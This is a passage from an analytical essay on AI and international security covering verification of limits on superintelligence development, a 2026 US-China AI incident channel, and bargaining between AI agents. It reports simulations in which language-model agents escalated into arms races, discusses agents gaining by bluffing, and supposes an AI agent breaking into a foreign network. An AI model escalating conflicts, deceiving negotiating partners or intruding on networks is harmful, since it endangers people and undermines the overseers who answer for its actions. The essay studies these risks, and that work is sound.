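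They also discuss making abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. This would reassure a rival only if it believed that every system it knew about was safe and that there were no secret ones. Two easier steps would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and to give Congress more control over first strikes, but neither would be enough alone.

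Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure. Suppose B sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it and a 50 per cent chance that A would abuse it. The chance of all three is 15 per cent, so B does not attack. If better intelligence raised the first two figures to 90 per cent but revealed nothing about A's intentions, the combined chance would be about 40 per cent and B would attack. Watching a rival's AI progress could therefore do the damage that Russian railway-building did before 1914. Openness about private companies may add to the damage. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

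### Verifying that nobody is racing

Limits on AI development would avoid the need to trust whoever won the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that racing to build it would in that case be self-defeating, because rivals would keep up if they could steal the research and might attack if they could not. Even the winner might lose control of its system, or lose its democracy to the few people who commanded the system.

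They conclude that each state would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their description implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their printed table seems to reverse these figures. A state then does better to hold back if it is at least 11 per cent sure that the other will. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

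The result depends heavily on how bad winning the race would be for the winner. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low figure, but a government confident that it could control its own system might not accept them.

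They argue that verification could work because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph without revealing anything new to a rival. They also expect such a project to be distinct from ordinary civilian AI, which looks optimistic now that companies sell the same general-purpose models to civilians and armed forces. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

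A photograph of a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked alike from outside although the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nothing comparable can yet show that an AI system is harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests AI inspectors that would check a project and report only whether it was keeping to the rules. It also proposes that states prepare cyberattacks to disable dangerous projects. The second proposal would make the first harder to carry out, because a state that expects sabotage will not want to show anyone how its data centres work. The same inspection trade-off kept Saddam Hussein from opening his palaces.

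### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China held an AI dialogue that *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first. Around the summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

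On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The planned incident channel is meant to carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

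After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

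An American AI agent could plausibly break into a Chinese network by mistake, and Washington could use the channel to say so before Beijing took it for an attack. But a government that had ordered the break-in would send the same message. The warning will be believable only if it comes with something that a government behind a deliberate break-in would be reluctant to share, such as technical details that help the other side expel the intruder.

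A promise to keep humans involved in decisions is harder to verify than any limit on missiles, because an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds still counts as involved.

### When AI systems do the bargaining

Hammond and colleagues consider negotiation between AI agents. Fearon's bargaining problem remains, since an agent can also gain by bluffing about how badly it wants a deal. They argue that more capable AI will not solve this by default, because the failures come from incentives, not a lack of skill.

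Language models are not reliably peaceful either. Hammond and colleagues report a simulation by Rivera and others in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated, sometimes into arms races, even from neutral starting conditions. In another test, 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best avoided collapse only 54 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are weak evidence about current rates, but they show that conflict can arise without human anger and pride.

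Software differs from governments most in what it can prove. An AI agent might let another agent inspect its code, but a human cabinet cannot reveal its thinking this way. In the first bargaining example, war would cost B either 10 or 35, and A gambled by demanding 95 of the 100 in dispute. If B could prove its cost, it would do so when the cost was 10, and A would demand only 70. If B offered no proof, A would conclude that the cost was 35 and demand 95. B would accept the demand in both cases, so there would be no war.

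Inspection could even help with secrets that are dangerous to share, such as a plan of attack. Hammond and colleagues cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that reveal private information only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for doing so. An agent could disclose the plan to a program verifiably unable to use it for anything except estimating who would win.

AI agents may also meet near-copies of themselves, which governments never do. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy, because the copy will probably make the same choice for the same reasons. That could prevent some fights, but only if the two agents really are alike, and rival states have strong reasons to train theirs differently.

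In practice, a language model's code is mostly billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Its owner can also retrain it after the inspection. This problem also applies to an agent bargaining for itself if its developer can change its goals.

Even if a state could prove what its bargaining agent will do, its government could still overrule the agent. The Shenzhen understanding would preserve that power for military action, so the other side would still have to judge the intentions of the people in charge.
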